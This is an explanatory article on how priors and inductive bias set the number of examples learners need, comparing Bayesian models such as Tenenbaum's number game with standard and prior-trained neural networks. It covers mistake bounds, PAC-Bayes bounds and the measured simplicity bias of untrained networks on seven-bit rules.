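# Learning speed of neural networks and of Bayesian learners with built-in priors

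## How a prior sets the number of examples a learner needs

A learner is a procedure that receives examples, usually inputs paired with their correct labels, and then predicts the labels of new inputs. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each rule that might explain the examples. If the prior suits the task, the learner can pick up a rule from a handful of examples. An artificial neural network that starts from random weights often needs many times more to reach the same accuracy. Much of this difference comes from what each learner assumes before it sees any examples, and in simple cases a short calculation shows how many examples a learner needs given its assumptions.

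### Two learners

A Bayesian learner works with a list of hypotheses. A hypothesis is one candidate rule that could have produced the examples, and the learner's prior is the probability it gives each hypothesis before it sees any of them. When a set of examples D arrives, the learner applies Bayes' rule:

P(h | D) = P(D | h) × P(h) / P(D)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of hypothesis h after the learner has seen the examples D. On the right-hand side, P(h) is the prior of h, P(D | h) is the probability of getting those examples if h is the true rule, and P(D) is that probability averaged over all hypotheses. Dividing by P(D) makes the posteriors add up to one.

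If the labels contain no errors, P(D | h) is 1 for a rule that fits every example and 0 for any other rule. The learner therefore eliminates the rules that don't fit and scales up the probabilities of the rest. It predicts a new label by a vote of the remaining rules, each weighted by its posterior probability. Haussler, Kearns and Schapire (1994) note in *Bounds on the Sample Complexity of Bayesian Learning* that no other procedure has a lower chance of a mistake when the true rule is drawn at random from the learner's prior.

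A standard network here means a neural network that starts from random weights and trains by gradient descent on the task alone. It consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by adjustable numbers, the weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. *Bayesian models and neural networks*, by Griffiths, Dasgupta and Grant, describes the training loop. Each pass squares the difference between the network's output and the correct one to get a loss, uses calculus to find how the loss changes with each weight, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The network has no list of rules at any point, and after training it computes the single rule that its final weights encode.

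A learning curve plots a learner's chance of a mistake on the next example against the number of examples it has already seen. The more sample-efficient of two learners is the one that needs fewer examples to reach a given level of performance, so its curve reaches that level first.

*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) gives a geometric account of why a weakly biased network's error falls slowly as examples are added. Many networks use piecewise-linear units, so they can only join straight pieces together, and the training data determine where the joints go. Rocha and colleagues fitted networks with twelve such units to the curve y = x². Increasing the number of examples from 5 to 150 raised the number of joints in use only from 10 to 12 but cut the error from 0.399 to 0.052, so nearly all of the gain came from better placement. The number of pieces needed grows quickly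 with the number of input dimensions. Keeping the error below ε on a curved target in d dimensions takes on the order of ε^(−d/2) pieces, which for an error of 0.01 means roughly a hundred pieces in two dimensions and ten billion in ten. That count applies when the network assumes nothing useful about the target, whereas a learner that starts with the right family of curves has only a few numbers to find.

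### Why some bias is unavoidable

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a learner with no assumptions cannot generalise. He defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples (quoted in Gordon and desJardins's 1995 survey of how learning systems select their biases). A Bayesian prior is one form of this inductive bias.

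In Mitchell's argument, a learner with no preference among labellings of the inputs keeps every labelling that agrees with the examples so far. For each remaining labelling that marks an unseen input positive, there is another that differs only in marking it negative. The remaining labellings are therefore evenly split on that input, and the learner has no basis for a prediction.

*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives an example in which a learner predicts whether bowls of oatmeal are tasty. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight kinds of bowl. Each kind is either tasty or not, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible labellings. After the learner has tasted six kinds, four labellings remain, one for each way of labelling the last two. Whatever the learner predicts for those two kinds, both predictions are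 right under one labelling, one is right under two labellings, and neither is right under the fourth.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer. If every labelling has a prior of 1/256, six examples leave four labellings with a posterior of 1/4 each. Any given untasted bowl is tasty in two of those four, so its probability of being tasty is still one half, as it was at the start. Tasting a seventh bowl would not change the probability for the eighth.

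This is a small case of the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s. According to the theorem, if all labellings count equally, every learning algorithm has an average error of one half on inputs outside its training set. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert uses the theorem to argue that even cross-validation, which means choosing among algorithms by their score on held-out examples, must correspond to a bias in favour of some rules over others.

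The no-free-lunch theorem shows much less about real tasks than its name suggests. It gives equal weight to all labellings, which keeps the probability of every unseen label at fifty-fifty whatever the evidence. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that this weighting, though it looks neutral, amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, and that Wolpert must defend the assumption. They accept a weaker claim, that any procedure that makes predictions from data alone fails on some task where another procedure succeeds. Every such learner therefore needs a bias, but it doesn't follow that all biases do equally well on the tasks people actually have.

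There is fairly strong evidence that real data are structured. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measure structure by the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. Very few random strings have a program much shorter than themselves; the chance of saving 20 bits or more is at most 1 in 524,288. But when Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of real tabular and image datasets, most of the label sets shrank far below their raw size. They infer that the same simplicity bias, a preference for rules with short descriptions, works in many fields, and they find it even in untrained networks. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, had already argued for a universal bias of this kind on all structured problems.

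"Universal" is too strong a word, though, because a simplicity bias may suit a great many tasks but cannot suit them all. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, returns to an argument for this by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Take any predictor that a computer can run, and build a sequence of bits by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. A computer can generate this sequence too, so the sequence follows a rule, but the predictor never learns to predict it.

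### Counting mistakes

How much a prior helps is easiest to work out when labels are binary and free of errors, the true rule (written h*) is among the hypotheses, and the learner predicts by weighted vote. The key quantity is the total prior weight of the hypotheses that still fit every example.

1. Before any examples, the total is 1.
2. When the learner makes a mistake, hypotheses with at least half of the surviving weight voted for the wrong label. The learner crosses out all of them, so the total drops to half its previous value or less. After M mistakes it is at most (1/2)^M.
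3. The true rule fits every example and always survives, so the total never drops below P(h*).

Steps 2 and 3 together give P(h*) ≤ (1/2)^M, and taking logarithms gives the mistake bound:

M ≤ log₂(1/P(h*))

Littlestone and Warmuth (1992) prove a more general version of this bound in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*. They assume nothing about where the examples come from, so their bound holds even if an opponent picks the examples to cause as many mistakes as possible.

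A learner that gives the true rule a prior of 1/4 makes at most 2 mistakes. With a prior of 1/1024 the limit is 10, and even with a prior of 2⁻³⁰, about one in a billion, it is only 30. If the prior is 0, the number of mistakes has no guaranteed limit, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by other numbers and no amount of evidence can raise it above zero.

The oatmeal learner with equal weight on all 256 labellings has a bound of 8 mistakes, one for each kind of bowl. This guarantee is trivial because any learner that remembers what it has tasted can match it. If the learner considers only rules that depend on at most one feature, eight remain: always tasty, never tasty, and two for each of the three features (tasty exactly when it is present, and tasty exactly when it is absent). Each has a prior of 1/8, and the bound falls to 3 mistakes.

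The rules' prior probabilities must add up to one, which limits how many rules can have a low mistake bound. At most four can have a bound of two mistakes, and at most 1,024 a bound of ten. Littlestone and Warmuth point out that changing the starting weights lowers the bound for some rules and raises it for others.

Real labels contain errors, and a single bad label would make the learner cross out the true rule. Littlestone and Warmuth instead shrink the weight of each hypothesis that predicted the wrong label. If the learner halves these weights each time its own prediction is wrong, it makes at most about 2.4 × (log₂(1/P(h*)) + m) mistakes, where m is the number of labels that the rule h* gets wrong.

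### From mistakes to examples

A learner can make few mistakes and still need more examples to identify the rule. For instance, it can taste a thousand bowls that are all hot, bright and odourless, make at most one mistake, and still be unable to tell whether the rule is about heat or colour.

The single-feature learner learns much faster from well-chosen bowls. Three are enough: one cold, dull and odourless, one hot, bright and odourless, and one hot, dull and reeking. Each of the eight rules gives a different pattern of labels on these bowls, so the learner can identify the right rule and label the other five kinds without tasting them. After the same three bowls, the learner with equal weight on all 256 labellings still has 32 left, and both labels remain equally likely for every kind it has not tried.

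Haussler and colleagues show that a binary label supplies at most one bit of information on average. Picking one of eight equally likely rules takes three bits, so a learner needs at least three labels on average. With 1,024 equally likely rules, it needs at least ten. It makes at most ten mistakes, and at most five in expectation by their averaged version of the bound.

When examples arrive at random, a different bound ties the prior to their number directly. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, states it for n independent examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis h satisfies

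true error ≤ training error + √[ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n ]

This formula holds for any prior chosen before the data arrive, regardless of how the learner found h. It therefore covers trained networks as well as Bayesian learners, though the bound is loose when the prior poorly describes which functions the network tends to learn.

A tighter bound holds for a learner that always outputs the most probable rule among those that fit every example. A rule with a true error above ε fits n random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^n. At most (ln(1/P(h*)) + ln(1/δ))/ε examples are needed to bring that probability below δ × P(h*). To get below 10% error with 95% confidence, 44 examples suffice when the true rule has a prior of 1/4, 100 when it has 1/1024, and 238 when it has 2⁻³⁰. Wilson's more general formula gives 220, 497 and 1,190. These are upper limits, and a learner may well need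 fewer. They grow slowly as the prior shrinks, so a prior some 270 million times smaller raises the requirement only between five and six times.

### Strength and match

A prior is strong when it puts most of its probability on a few rules. It is matched when it gives substantial probability to the rules that occur in the task. A strong prior that is not matched is worse than having hardly any prior.

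Suppose a task draws its rule from a set of four, each equally often. A learner that gives each of the four a prior of 1/4 makes at most 2 mistakes. A learner that spreads its prior evenly over 1,024 rules, including those four, makes at most 10. A learner that puts most of its prior on other rules and leaves only 2⁻²⁰ for each of the four makes at most 20. Haussler and colleagues split such a bound into two parts. The first is the uncertainty in the task itself, here 2 bits, which every learner faces. The second is a penalty for the distance between the learner's prior and the true frequencies of the rules, which is 0, 8 and 18 bits for these three learners, respectively.

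A prior fails most seriously when it gives the true rule zero weight. Suppose oatmeal is tasty only when it is both hot and bright. The single-feature learner tastes its three bowls and finds only the second tasty. The one rule that fits is "tasty exactly when bright", so the learner becomes certain of it. A cold, bright bowl, which is not tasty, then refutes that rule and leaves the learner with no hypothesis.

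A learner can allow for labellings outside the eight simple rules by putting half its weight on those rules and spreading the other half over the remaining 248 labellings. Each simple rule then has a prior of 1/16, so its bound rises from three mistakes to four. Every other labelling has a bound of eight, no worse than rote memory. Sterkenburg gives the corresponding result for learners that predict with probabilities. Their total log loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities they gave to the actual outcomes. On any sequence, a mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any component by at most the negative logarithm of the component's starting weight.

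Wilson recommends giving both networks and other flexible models a soft preference for some solutions without ruling any out. He illustrates this by fitting polynomials to simple and complicated curves. For both kinds of curve, and at every training set size he tried, a 15th-order polynomial with a penalty that rises with each power of x did at least as well as a 2nd-order polynomial and an unpenalised 15th-order one.

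A broader prior requires more computation. A learner that predicts by vote must run every hypothesis in its pool, and Littlestone and Warmuth warn that many classes of rules are too large for this to be practical, even though the number of mistakes grows only with the logarithm of the pool's size. With 2³⁰ equally weighted rules, the learner risks only 30 mistakes, but its first prediction takes over a billion evaluations. A neural network makes a prediction with one pass through its weights, however many rules it could represent.

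### Where a network's prior comes from

A standard network also has a prior, but an implicit one. Griffiths and colleagues show that weight decay, a routine step that shrinks every weight slightly at each update, has the same effect as a bell-shaped prior on the weights, centred at zero. Stopping training early has a similar effect in special cases. But the weights are numbers inside the network, and it is hard to tell what a preference for small ones implies for rules about oatmeal or grammar.

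Someone who knows more about the task can add that knowledge in three places:

- The architecture, the layout of units and connections, makes some functions easier to represent than others, and *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) treats this choice as an assumption about the desired function that precedes any observation.
- The starting weights can come from earlier training on many related tasks, so that a few steps of gradient descent are enough for the next one, a procedure that Griffiths and colleagues interpret as learning the mean of a prior.
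- The training data can include artificial tasks or examples that the designer samples from a chosen prior, so that the network comes to favour the rules that are common in the sample.

A prior helps only if its assumptions are right for the problem, a point Rocha and colleagues stress about structure that designers build into an architecture by hand. A learner that needs few examples may also have required a lot of earlier training, or may be unable to learn anything else. A comparison of two learners on the same task should therefore consider what prior each had, how many examples it needed, how much other computation it required, and what range of rules it can still learn.

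## Number concepts learned from one to four examples

In the number game, a computer program accepts some of the numbers from 1 to 100 and rejects the rest, following a hidden rule such as "odd" or "between 30 and 45". The player sees a few random numbers that the program accepts, then judges which others it would accept. Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist, devised the game in the late 1990s to study how people learn a concept from few examples. It is a good first case because a learner's whole prior can be described in one paragraph.

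In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum (2000) showed eight people one to four example numbers and had them rate how likely each of 30 test numbers was to belong with the examples. When the only example was 16, they gave most numbers similar ratings, with a slight preference for 8 over 9 and for 17 over 87. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated the powers of two near 1 and everything else near 0. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, which fit no simple rule, their ratings fell with distance from the examples, reaching less than one half about 2 or 3 below the smallest example and above the largest.

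Logic doesn't force any of these answers. The numbers 16, 8, 2 and 64 are also all even, and all below 80.

### The hypotheses and their prior

Tenenbaum's Bayesian learner has 5,083 hypotheses, each a set of numbers. Of these, 5,050 are intervals (unbroken runs such as 16 to 23). The other 33 are mathematical: odd, even, square, cube and prime numbers, multiples and powers of small numbers, and numbers that share a last digit.

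The mathematical sets split half of the prior equally, so each has a prior of 1/66. The intervals share the other half according to their length. Intervals of about ten numbers get the most, and very long ones get almost nothing. Tenenbaum could adjust two settings to fit people's ratings: the share of the prior that goes to mathematical sets and the typical length of an interval.

This is a strong prior. If the learner were told after each guess whether it was right, it would make at most six mistakes on any of the mathematical sets, by the mistake bound. If the prior put equal weight on all 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets, the bound would be 100.

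### The size principle

For the oatmeal learner, P(D | h) was 1 for every rule that fit the examples. The number game is different because the examples are random members of the hidden set. A set with |h| members yields any particular one of them with probability 1/|h|, so for n independent examples

P(D | h) = (1/|h|)ⁿ if h contains every example, and 0 otherwise.

This quantity is the likelihood of h. Tenenbaum's size principle follows from it. Among sets that contain all the examples, a smaller set has a higher likelihood, and its advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. Four sets that each contain 16, 8, 2 and 64 illustrate this.

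| Hypothesis | Members | Likelihood compared with powers of two |
|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | 50 | about 4,800 times lower |
| Powers of two | 6 | the same |
| Powers of two except 32 | 5 | about 2 times higher |
| Only 2, 8, 16 and 64 | 4 | about 5 times higher |

The first ratio is (50/6)⁴. The likelihood ratio of the powers of two to the even numbers is only 8 to 1 after one example, 69 to 1 after two, and 579 to 1 after three. Both sets have the same prior, so these are also the posterior odds. After 16 alone, the powers of four (4, 16 and 64) are favored over the powers of two by 2 to 1, until the example 8 rules them out.

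The size principle alone can't favor "powers of two" over the narrower sets in the last two rows. The likelihood of "powers of two except 32" is (6/5)⁴ times that of "powers of two", and the likelihood of the set of exactly the four examples is (6/4)⁴ times as high. On likelihood alone, the best hypothesis is always that the program accepts only the numbers already seen, and only the prior rules this out. Tenenbaum's list gives such sets no weight, though the "except 32" rule would lose to "powers of two" even if its prior were a little under half as large.

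The size principle also cannot make up for a uniform prior. If all 2¹⁰⁰ sets are equally probable at the start, then after the examples 16, 8, 2 and 64, the number 32 is still exactly as likely to belong to the concept as 87.

The same formula accounts for people's graded answers. For 16, 23, 19 and 20, the smallest interval that fits runs from 16 to 23 and has 8 members. The interval from 15 to 24 has 10, so its likelihood is lower by a factor of only (10/8)⁴, or about 2.4. Many such intervals keep some posterior probability, and averaging over them gives a probability of belonging to the concept that falls gradually as numbers get farther from the examples.

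### How well the predictions matched people

The learner's predictions had an R² of 0.91 with people's average ratings, meaning that they accounted for 91% of the variation in those ratings. Tenenbaum also tested two simpler versions with the same hypotheses. The first dropped the size principle and treated all sets that fit the examples as equally likely to produce them. It did well after one example, but its predictions failed to narrow after four, and its R² was 0.74. The second used only the smallest set that fit the examples. This worked for 16, 8, 2 and 64 but made the predictions far too narrow after one example, and its R² was 0.47.

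The number of examples such a learner needs depends on how much its hypotheses overlap. In a word-learning experiment with photographs, people restricted an invented name to dalmatians after seeing three dalmatians with that name, as the Bayesian model predicted (R² of 0.98). When the concepts were rectangles in a space of continuous features, many rectangles of nearly the same size always fit the examples, and convergence took around 50 examples.

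One can fairly object that Tenenbaum picked hypotheses that suit people, which gives the model an advantage in predicting their judgments. He took the two kinds of hypothesis from an analysis of how similar people find the digits 0 to 9, which produced groups such as {2, 4, 8} and {1, 2, 3, 4}, and then extended them by hand to 100.

The two cut-down versions of the model had the same built-in advantage and did much worse, which is decent evidence for the size principle and for combining the predictions of several hypotheses. The comparison doesn't show that the list of hypotheses is right, and eight people are too few to settle that.

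### Hypotheses from a language model

A learner can avoid a fixed list if something else supplies the candidates. Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, used a language model for this, in four steps:

1. Codex, an OpenAI model for text and code, reads the example numbers and completes the sentence "The number is…" up to 100 times.
2. Codex translates each completion into a short program, which runs on every number from 1 to 100 to find the members of the set.
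3. Bayes' rule weighs each candidate by its prior and by the size principle, with a small allowance for stray examples.
4. The candidates vote on each test number.

The prior is a score computed from the wording of the hypothesis, and Ellis tuned it on Tenenbaum's human ratings. With 100 proposals, R² was 0.95 on ratings left out of the tuning. An untuned prior also gave a decent fit. The fit was much worse when the hypotheses were in Python rather than English, and it was poor when Codex proposed them without seeing the examples, because there are too many possible number rules to guess from. When asked directly whether each number belonged, GPT-4 gave answers quite unlike people's. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, likewise found that language models relied more on mathematical rules than people did and needed more examples to generalise.

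Ellis also tested the method on a larger data set, in which 1,596 people learned 112 logical concepts about coloured shapes, such as "the largest blue object". With 100 proposals per batch of shapes, it accounted for 81% of the variation in people's answers. A rival model that searched formulas in a hand-built logical language did slightly worse, even with about a billion search steps. Ellis then added two concepts, "shapes with the majority colour" and "shapes with the least common colour". People learned the harder one, the least common colour, after three batches, and Ellis's model predicted four. The rival model could never learn either concept because its 28 building blocks could not express them, which meant its prior on both was zero.

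This weakens but does not remove the objection that the hypotheses are hand-picked. Nobody wrote the list, but Codex learned from text that people wrote, and the prior was tuned to people's ratings. Ellis grants that the modeller gains new freedom in choosing models and prompts, while no longer needing to design a logical language. The method also relies on a very large amount of pre-training (general training on text and code before the game begins), so "four examples" leaves out most of the learner's training data.

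A prior borrowed from people is a legitimate source of sample efficiency in these experiments. People also chose the hidden rules, so a prior based on human habits of thought matches the task. The same prior would be a poor match for sets of numbers that no person would find interesting.

### A network trained on concepts from a prior

Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths (2024), in *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks*, put a prior of this kind into an ordinary network. They used logical concepts about objects with three or four yes-or-no features. Their prior came from Rational Rules, an earlier Bayesian model that gives shorter logical formulas higher probability. They sampled 10,000 concepts from this prior, each with up to 20 labelled examples, and trained the network on them by meta-learning, which means training on many tasks so that a new one of the same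 kind needs fewer examples. The resulting prior-trained network has starting weights that favour short formulas.

In the main test, people and models were given nine of the 16 possible objects, each labeled A or B, and then classified all 16. The prior-trained network's answers had an R² of 0.95 with people's, close to the 0.98 of Rational Rules itself. A standard network with the same architecture had an R² of 0.

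The standard network's zero needs careful interpretation, because the network gave every object a probability of 0.52 of being an A, including the nine whose labels it had just seen. It had barely begun to fit its examples. The comparison therefore shows how much a network with a good starting point can learn in very little training, but not how the standard network would do after many more passes over the same nine examples.

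The paper's learning curves have the same limitation when used as evidence on sample efficiency. They plot error against the number of training passes, from one to eight, or against a setting for how noisy the labels are, not against the number of examples. They do show that the prior-trained network finds roughly the same concepts hard as people do. In a classic set of six concepts, both find a rule about one feature easiest and a concept with no short description hardest. In another pair, both do better on the concept that no weighted sum of the features can separate, although a network might be expected to do better on the separable one.

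The prior did not transfer to the network for every concept. One concept put an object in category A when its third and fourth features matched, a rule that takes a long formula and so has a low prior. The network labelled the eight training objects almost perfectly. But for a new object with all four features absent, which the rule puts in A, it gave category A a probability of only 0.14, compared with 0.66 for people and 0.56 for Rational Rules. The network's R² with people on this concept was 0.56, compared with 0.95 for Rational Rules. Marinescu and colleagues suggest that such rules were too rare among the sampled concepts for the network to learn to handle them. A network that learns its prior from samples only roughly approximates it for unlikely concepts, whereas a Bayesian learner can apply even a low prior exactly.

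### Adding people's own answers

Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, use a method they call Bayesian distillation with behavioural tuning. They first train a network on tasks sampled from a Bayesian model, then continue training it on people's answers. The network is a transformer, the design behind current language models, with 30 million weights. It takes the examples and the question together as input and answers in one pass, without changing its weights.

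After the first stage, which used 100,000 sampled tasks for the number game, the network copied the Bayesian model almost exactly. The two models' predictions on new sets of numbers had a correlation of 0.997. The network makes its predictions in a single pass instead of averaging over 5,084 hypotheses, but it needs a long training run first.

The human answers came from an online experiment by Bigelow and Piantadosi (2016), which was much larger than Tenenbaum's. The record of their data lists 272,700 yes-or-no responses from 606 people, who saw one to four numbers at a time. Lake and colleagues tuned the network on 178 sets of numbers and tested it on 51 others. The other three case studies covered logical concepts like those in Ellis's larger test, the classic category-learning task with younger and older adults, and an invented language whose words people had to turn into sequences of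 colours. The table gives each model's total log loss on people's held-out answers, so lower is better.

| Task | Bayesian model | Network, prior only | Network, human answers only | Network, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number game | 31,333 | 31,436 | 31,465 | 28,158 |
| Logical concepts | 79,023 | 77,250 | 106,926 | 69,424 |
| Classic categories | 5,554 | 5,601 | 5,925 | 5,261 |
| Invented language | not computed | 466 | 1,654 | 344 |

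In all four tasks, the network without a prior did worst and the network with both kinds of training did best. The benefit was clearest in the invented-language task, where data from only 166 people were enough to tune 30 million weights, provided that the network was trained on the sampled tasks first. The tuning also seems to generalise beyond a single experiment. In the classic task, a network tuned on one laboratory's participants predicted the responses of participants in a different study, run six years later, almost as well as a network tuned on that study's own participants.

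These results also better test how well Tenenbaum's hypotheses match people's judgments. On the 51 held-out sets, his model's correlation with people was 0.66 (an R² of about 0.44), far below the original 0.91. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since Tenenbaum used ratings and designed his sets to show either a clear rule or a clear range. Still, the model evidently fits people less well than the first experiment suggested. The fully trained network reached a correlation of 0.81.

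The pair 66 and 78 shows one source of the gap. Up to 100, there are 16 multiples of six and 50 even numbers, so the size principle favours multiples of six by (50/16)², or about 10 to 1. The Bayesian model gives multiples of six a posterior of 0.53 and even numbers 0.05. People mostly miss the multiples of six, and the tuned network's answers look much more like "even numbers". For 8, 80 and 48, the Bayesian model puts 0.89 on multiples of eight, but people also accept numbers that end in 8, even though 80 does not. Tenenbaum's model gives any rule that excludes one of the examples a likelihood of zero, whatever the rule's prior.

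That may be why a better prior alone hardly helped. When Lake and colleagues fitted a separate prior weight for each of the 5,084 hypotheses, the correlation rose only from 0.66 to 0.67. It rose to 0.78 when they also gave each hypothesis its own flexible likelihood. So the objection about hand-picked hypotheses was partly right, but much of the misfit seems to come from how strictly the model connects hypotheses to examples.

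In the logical and classic tasks, too, tuning on data from people moved the network towards simpler rules than the modeller's prior favoured. Tuning did not improve its accuracy on the logical concepts, which was 69% both before and after, while people averaged 78%. In the invented language, the network with only the Bayesian prior made far fewer mistakes than people, and tuning led it to make some of their mistakes, such as giving each word exactly one colour.

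## Rules on seven bits and the prior of an untrained network

Tenenbaum wrote his learner's prior himself, and Marinescu and colleagues trained their network on samples from a written prior, but nobody writes a prior for a standard network. Researchers often call a standard network's inductive bias weak. That is hard to check for most tasks, because nobody can list the rules the network might compute, but a task with seven yes-or-no inputs is small enough to attempt this check.

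Seven such inputs give 2⁷ = 128 possible cases. A rule answers yes or no to each case, so there are 2¹²⁸ rules, or about 3 × 10³⁸. After a learner has seen the correct labels of 64 cases, 2⁶⁴ rules still fit, roughly 18 billion billion. A learner that gives every rule the same prior has the same problem as the oatmeal learner that considered all 256 labellings, and gets half of the unseen cases wrong on average. If networks had no useful bias, they would do equally badly.

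### Networks that fit random labels

The question became pressing when Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced the true labels in two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with random ones. Several ordinary image networks still reached zero training error. They did no better than chance on new pictures, because the random labels were unrelated to the images. Yet networks of the same design, size and training method generalise well when the labels are true. Weight decay and similar precautions sometimes helped, but the networks could generalise without them.

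This was awkward for the learning theory of the time, which tied a learner's error to the number of rules it could output. If a learner chooses among N rules and its choice fits n random examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ

error ≤ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) / n

With all 2¹²⁸ rules on seven bits, 64 examples and 95% confidence, the right-hand side is 1.43. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the guarantee does not limit it. Any learner flexible enough to fit random labels faces the same difficulty, and the theory did not explain why such a learner should ever generalise.

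A bound that David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s avoids the difficulty by replacing N with 1/P(h), where P(h) is the prior of the rule the learner ends up with. It is the earlier formula for the number of examples, solved for the error. If the rule has a prior of 1/100, the guaranteed error after 64 examples is 12%, even though the learner allows all the other rules. Wilson recommends this kind of soft preference. A network with such a preference could fit random labels and still generalise from true ones, provided the true labels follow a rule to which its prior gives substantial probability.

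### Measuring the prior

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured the preference directly. They defined the prior of a rule as the probability that an untrained network with random weights computes it. Their network had seven inputs and two layers of 40 units. They drew its weights at random up to ten billion times and counted how often each rule came up. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, did the same with 100 million draws for a network with ten layers of 40 units, large enough to express all 2¹²⁸ rules.

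The counts are extremely uneven, and a single unit shows why. Suppose the unit multiplies seven inputs, each 0 or 1, by seven random weights and outputs yes if the total is above zero and no otherwise. It outputs no in all 128 cases exactly when none of the weights is positive, which has a probability of 1 in 2⁷. Under an equal prior, the same rule would have a probability of 1 in 2¹²⁸. In an earlier paper, *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019), Mingard and colleagues proved that such a unit is equally likely to produce any number of yes outputs, although rules with about 64 of them vastly outnumber rules with only a few. They also proved that, in infinitely wide networks of piecewise-linear units, the bias towards rules that give mostly yes or mostly no grows with the number of layers.

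Lopsided rules are simple, but some perfectly balanced rules are also easy to describe, such as the one that alternates between no and yes down the list of cases. To count such rules as simple, Mingard and colleagues wrote each rule as a string of 128 answers, with the cases in numerical order, and computed its Lempel-Ziv complexity, a measure from data compression. An algorithm reads through the string and adds each new pattern to a dictionary. The complexity K is proportional to the number of patterns, averaged over a forward and a backward reading. A string of 128 identical answers scores 7, and the highest score among 100 million random strings was 179.

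For the usual range of starting weights, the prior falls off roughly as

P(f) ∝ 2^(−K(f))

so each additional bit of complexity halves a rule's probability. Valle Pérez and colleagues also found that the ranking of rules follows Zipf's law, with the r-th most common rule having a probability of about 1/(89r). The most common rule then has a prior of about 1%, and the thousandth about 1 in 89,000. Over all 2¹²⁸ rules, the probabilities would span about 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolation, since ten billion draws cannot reveal a rule that comes up once in 10³⁰.

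The number of rules with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so a prior that falls steeply with complexity doesn't by itself make a simple outcome likely. In the normal network, the falling probability of each rule and the rising number of rules approximately cancel, so all levels of complexity get similar shares of the prior.

A slightly weaker bias towards simplicity would upset this balance. If the prior fell only as 2^(−0.9K), a level 100 bits more complex would get 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times as much total probability. A learner could then favour each simple rule over each complex one by an enormous factor and still nearly always produce a complex rule.

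### Predicting what gradient descent finds

Random draws are not how anyone trains a network. Gradient descent could in principle end up at rules that random draws almost never produce. Mingard and colleagues tested this by trying to predict the outcome of training from Bayes' rule alone:

1. They took the prior probability of each complexity level from the random draws.
2. They estimated the likelihood, which is about (1 − ε)ⁿ for a rule with error ε. A rule that is wrong on 10% of cases, for example, fits 64 random ones about once in 850 tries. At each complexity level, they averaged this quantity over the five rules closest to the target.
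3. They multiplied prior by likelihood and rescaled the results to add up to one.
4. They compared this posterior with the rules that 1,000 networks had learned by gradient descent, each from different starting weights and a different training set.

The prediction uses no information about gradient descent, yet it matched the main shape of the results for simple and complex targets and for training sets of different sizes. Averaging over one rule or fifty instead of five made little difference. With squared error as the loss, very wide networks allow a nearly exact Bayesian calculation, whose results also agreed closely with those of gradient descent.

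The match is in how complex the learned rules are, not which individual rules come up, and the second step is a crude approximation. Still, this is good evidence that the prior largely determines what these small networks learn. Gradient descent seems to be mainly an efficient way to find a rule that fits, with about the probability random sampling would give it.

### Weakening the prior

A network's design and its prior usually change together, so it is hard to tell which of them is responsible for good results. Mingard and colleagues separated them by using tanh units, whose output follows an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1. When the starting weights are large, small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. After many layers, two cases that differ in a single input can get almost unrelated answers. The 2023 preprint of *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* proves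 that the prior of an infinitely wide network becomes exactly uniform as the depth and the weight scale go to infinity. The method depends on using tanh units, because ordinary piecewise-linear units show no such change.

Raising the scale of the weights from 1 to 8 takes a ten-layer network only part of the way to that limit. Mingard and colleagues estimate that at scale 8 the simplest rules are still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average rule. The average rule has a probability of 3 × 10⁻³⁹, so even the simplest rules have a probability of only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ each. The table shows what McAllester's bound would guarantee for one of the simplest rules under each prior.

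| Prior | Probability of one of the simplest rules | Guaranteed error after 64 random cases, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Weight scale 1 | about 1 in 89, from Zipf's law | at most 12% |
| Weight scale 8 | about 3 in 10¹⁴ | at most 53% |
| Equal for all rules | 1 in 2¹²⁸ | none |

These are upper limits, not measured error rates, but the experiments showed the same pattern. Mingard and colleagues trained networks that started at scale 1 and at scale 8 until they fit 64 cases perfectly, then tested them on the other 64. On simple targets, the scale 8 networks made considerably more errors than the scale 1 networks. The gap narrowed as the targets became more complex, and both did poorly on very complex ones. The most common rule learned at scale 1 was typically simpler than the target, while the rules learned at scale 8 were typically more complex. In one test with 100 labelled cases,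 10,000 samples at scale 1 included no rule with a complexity above about 70, and 10,000 at scale 8 included none below it.

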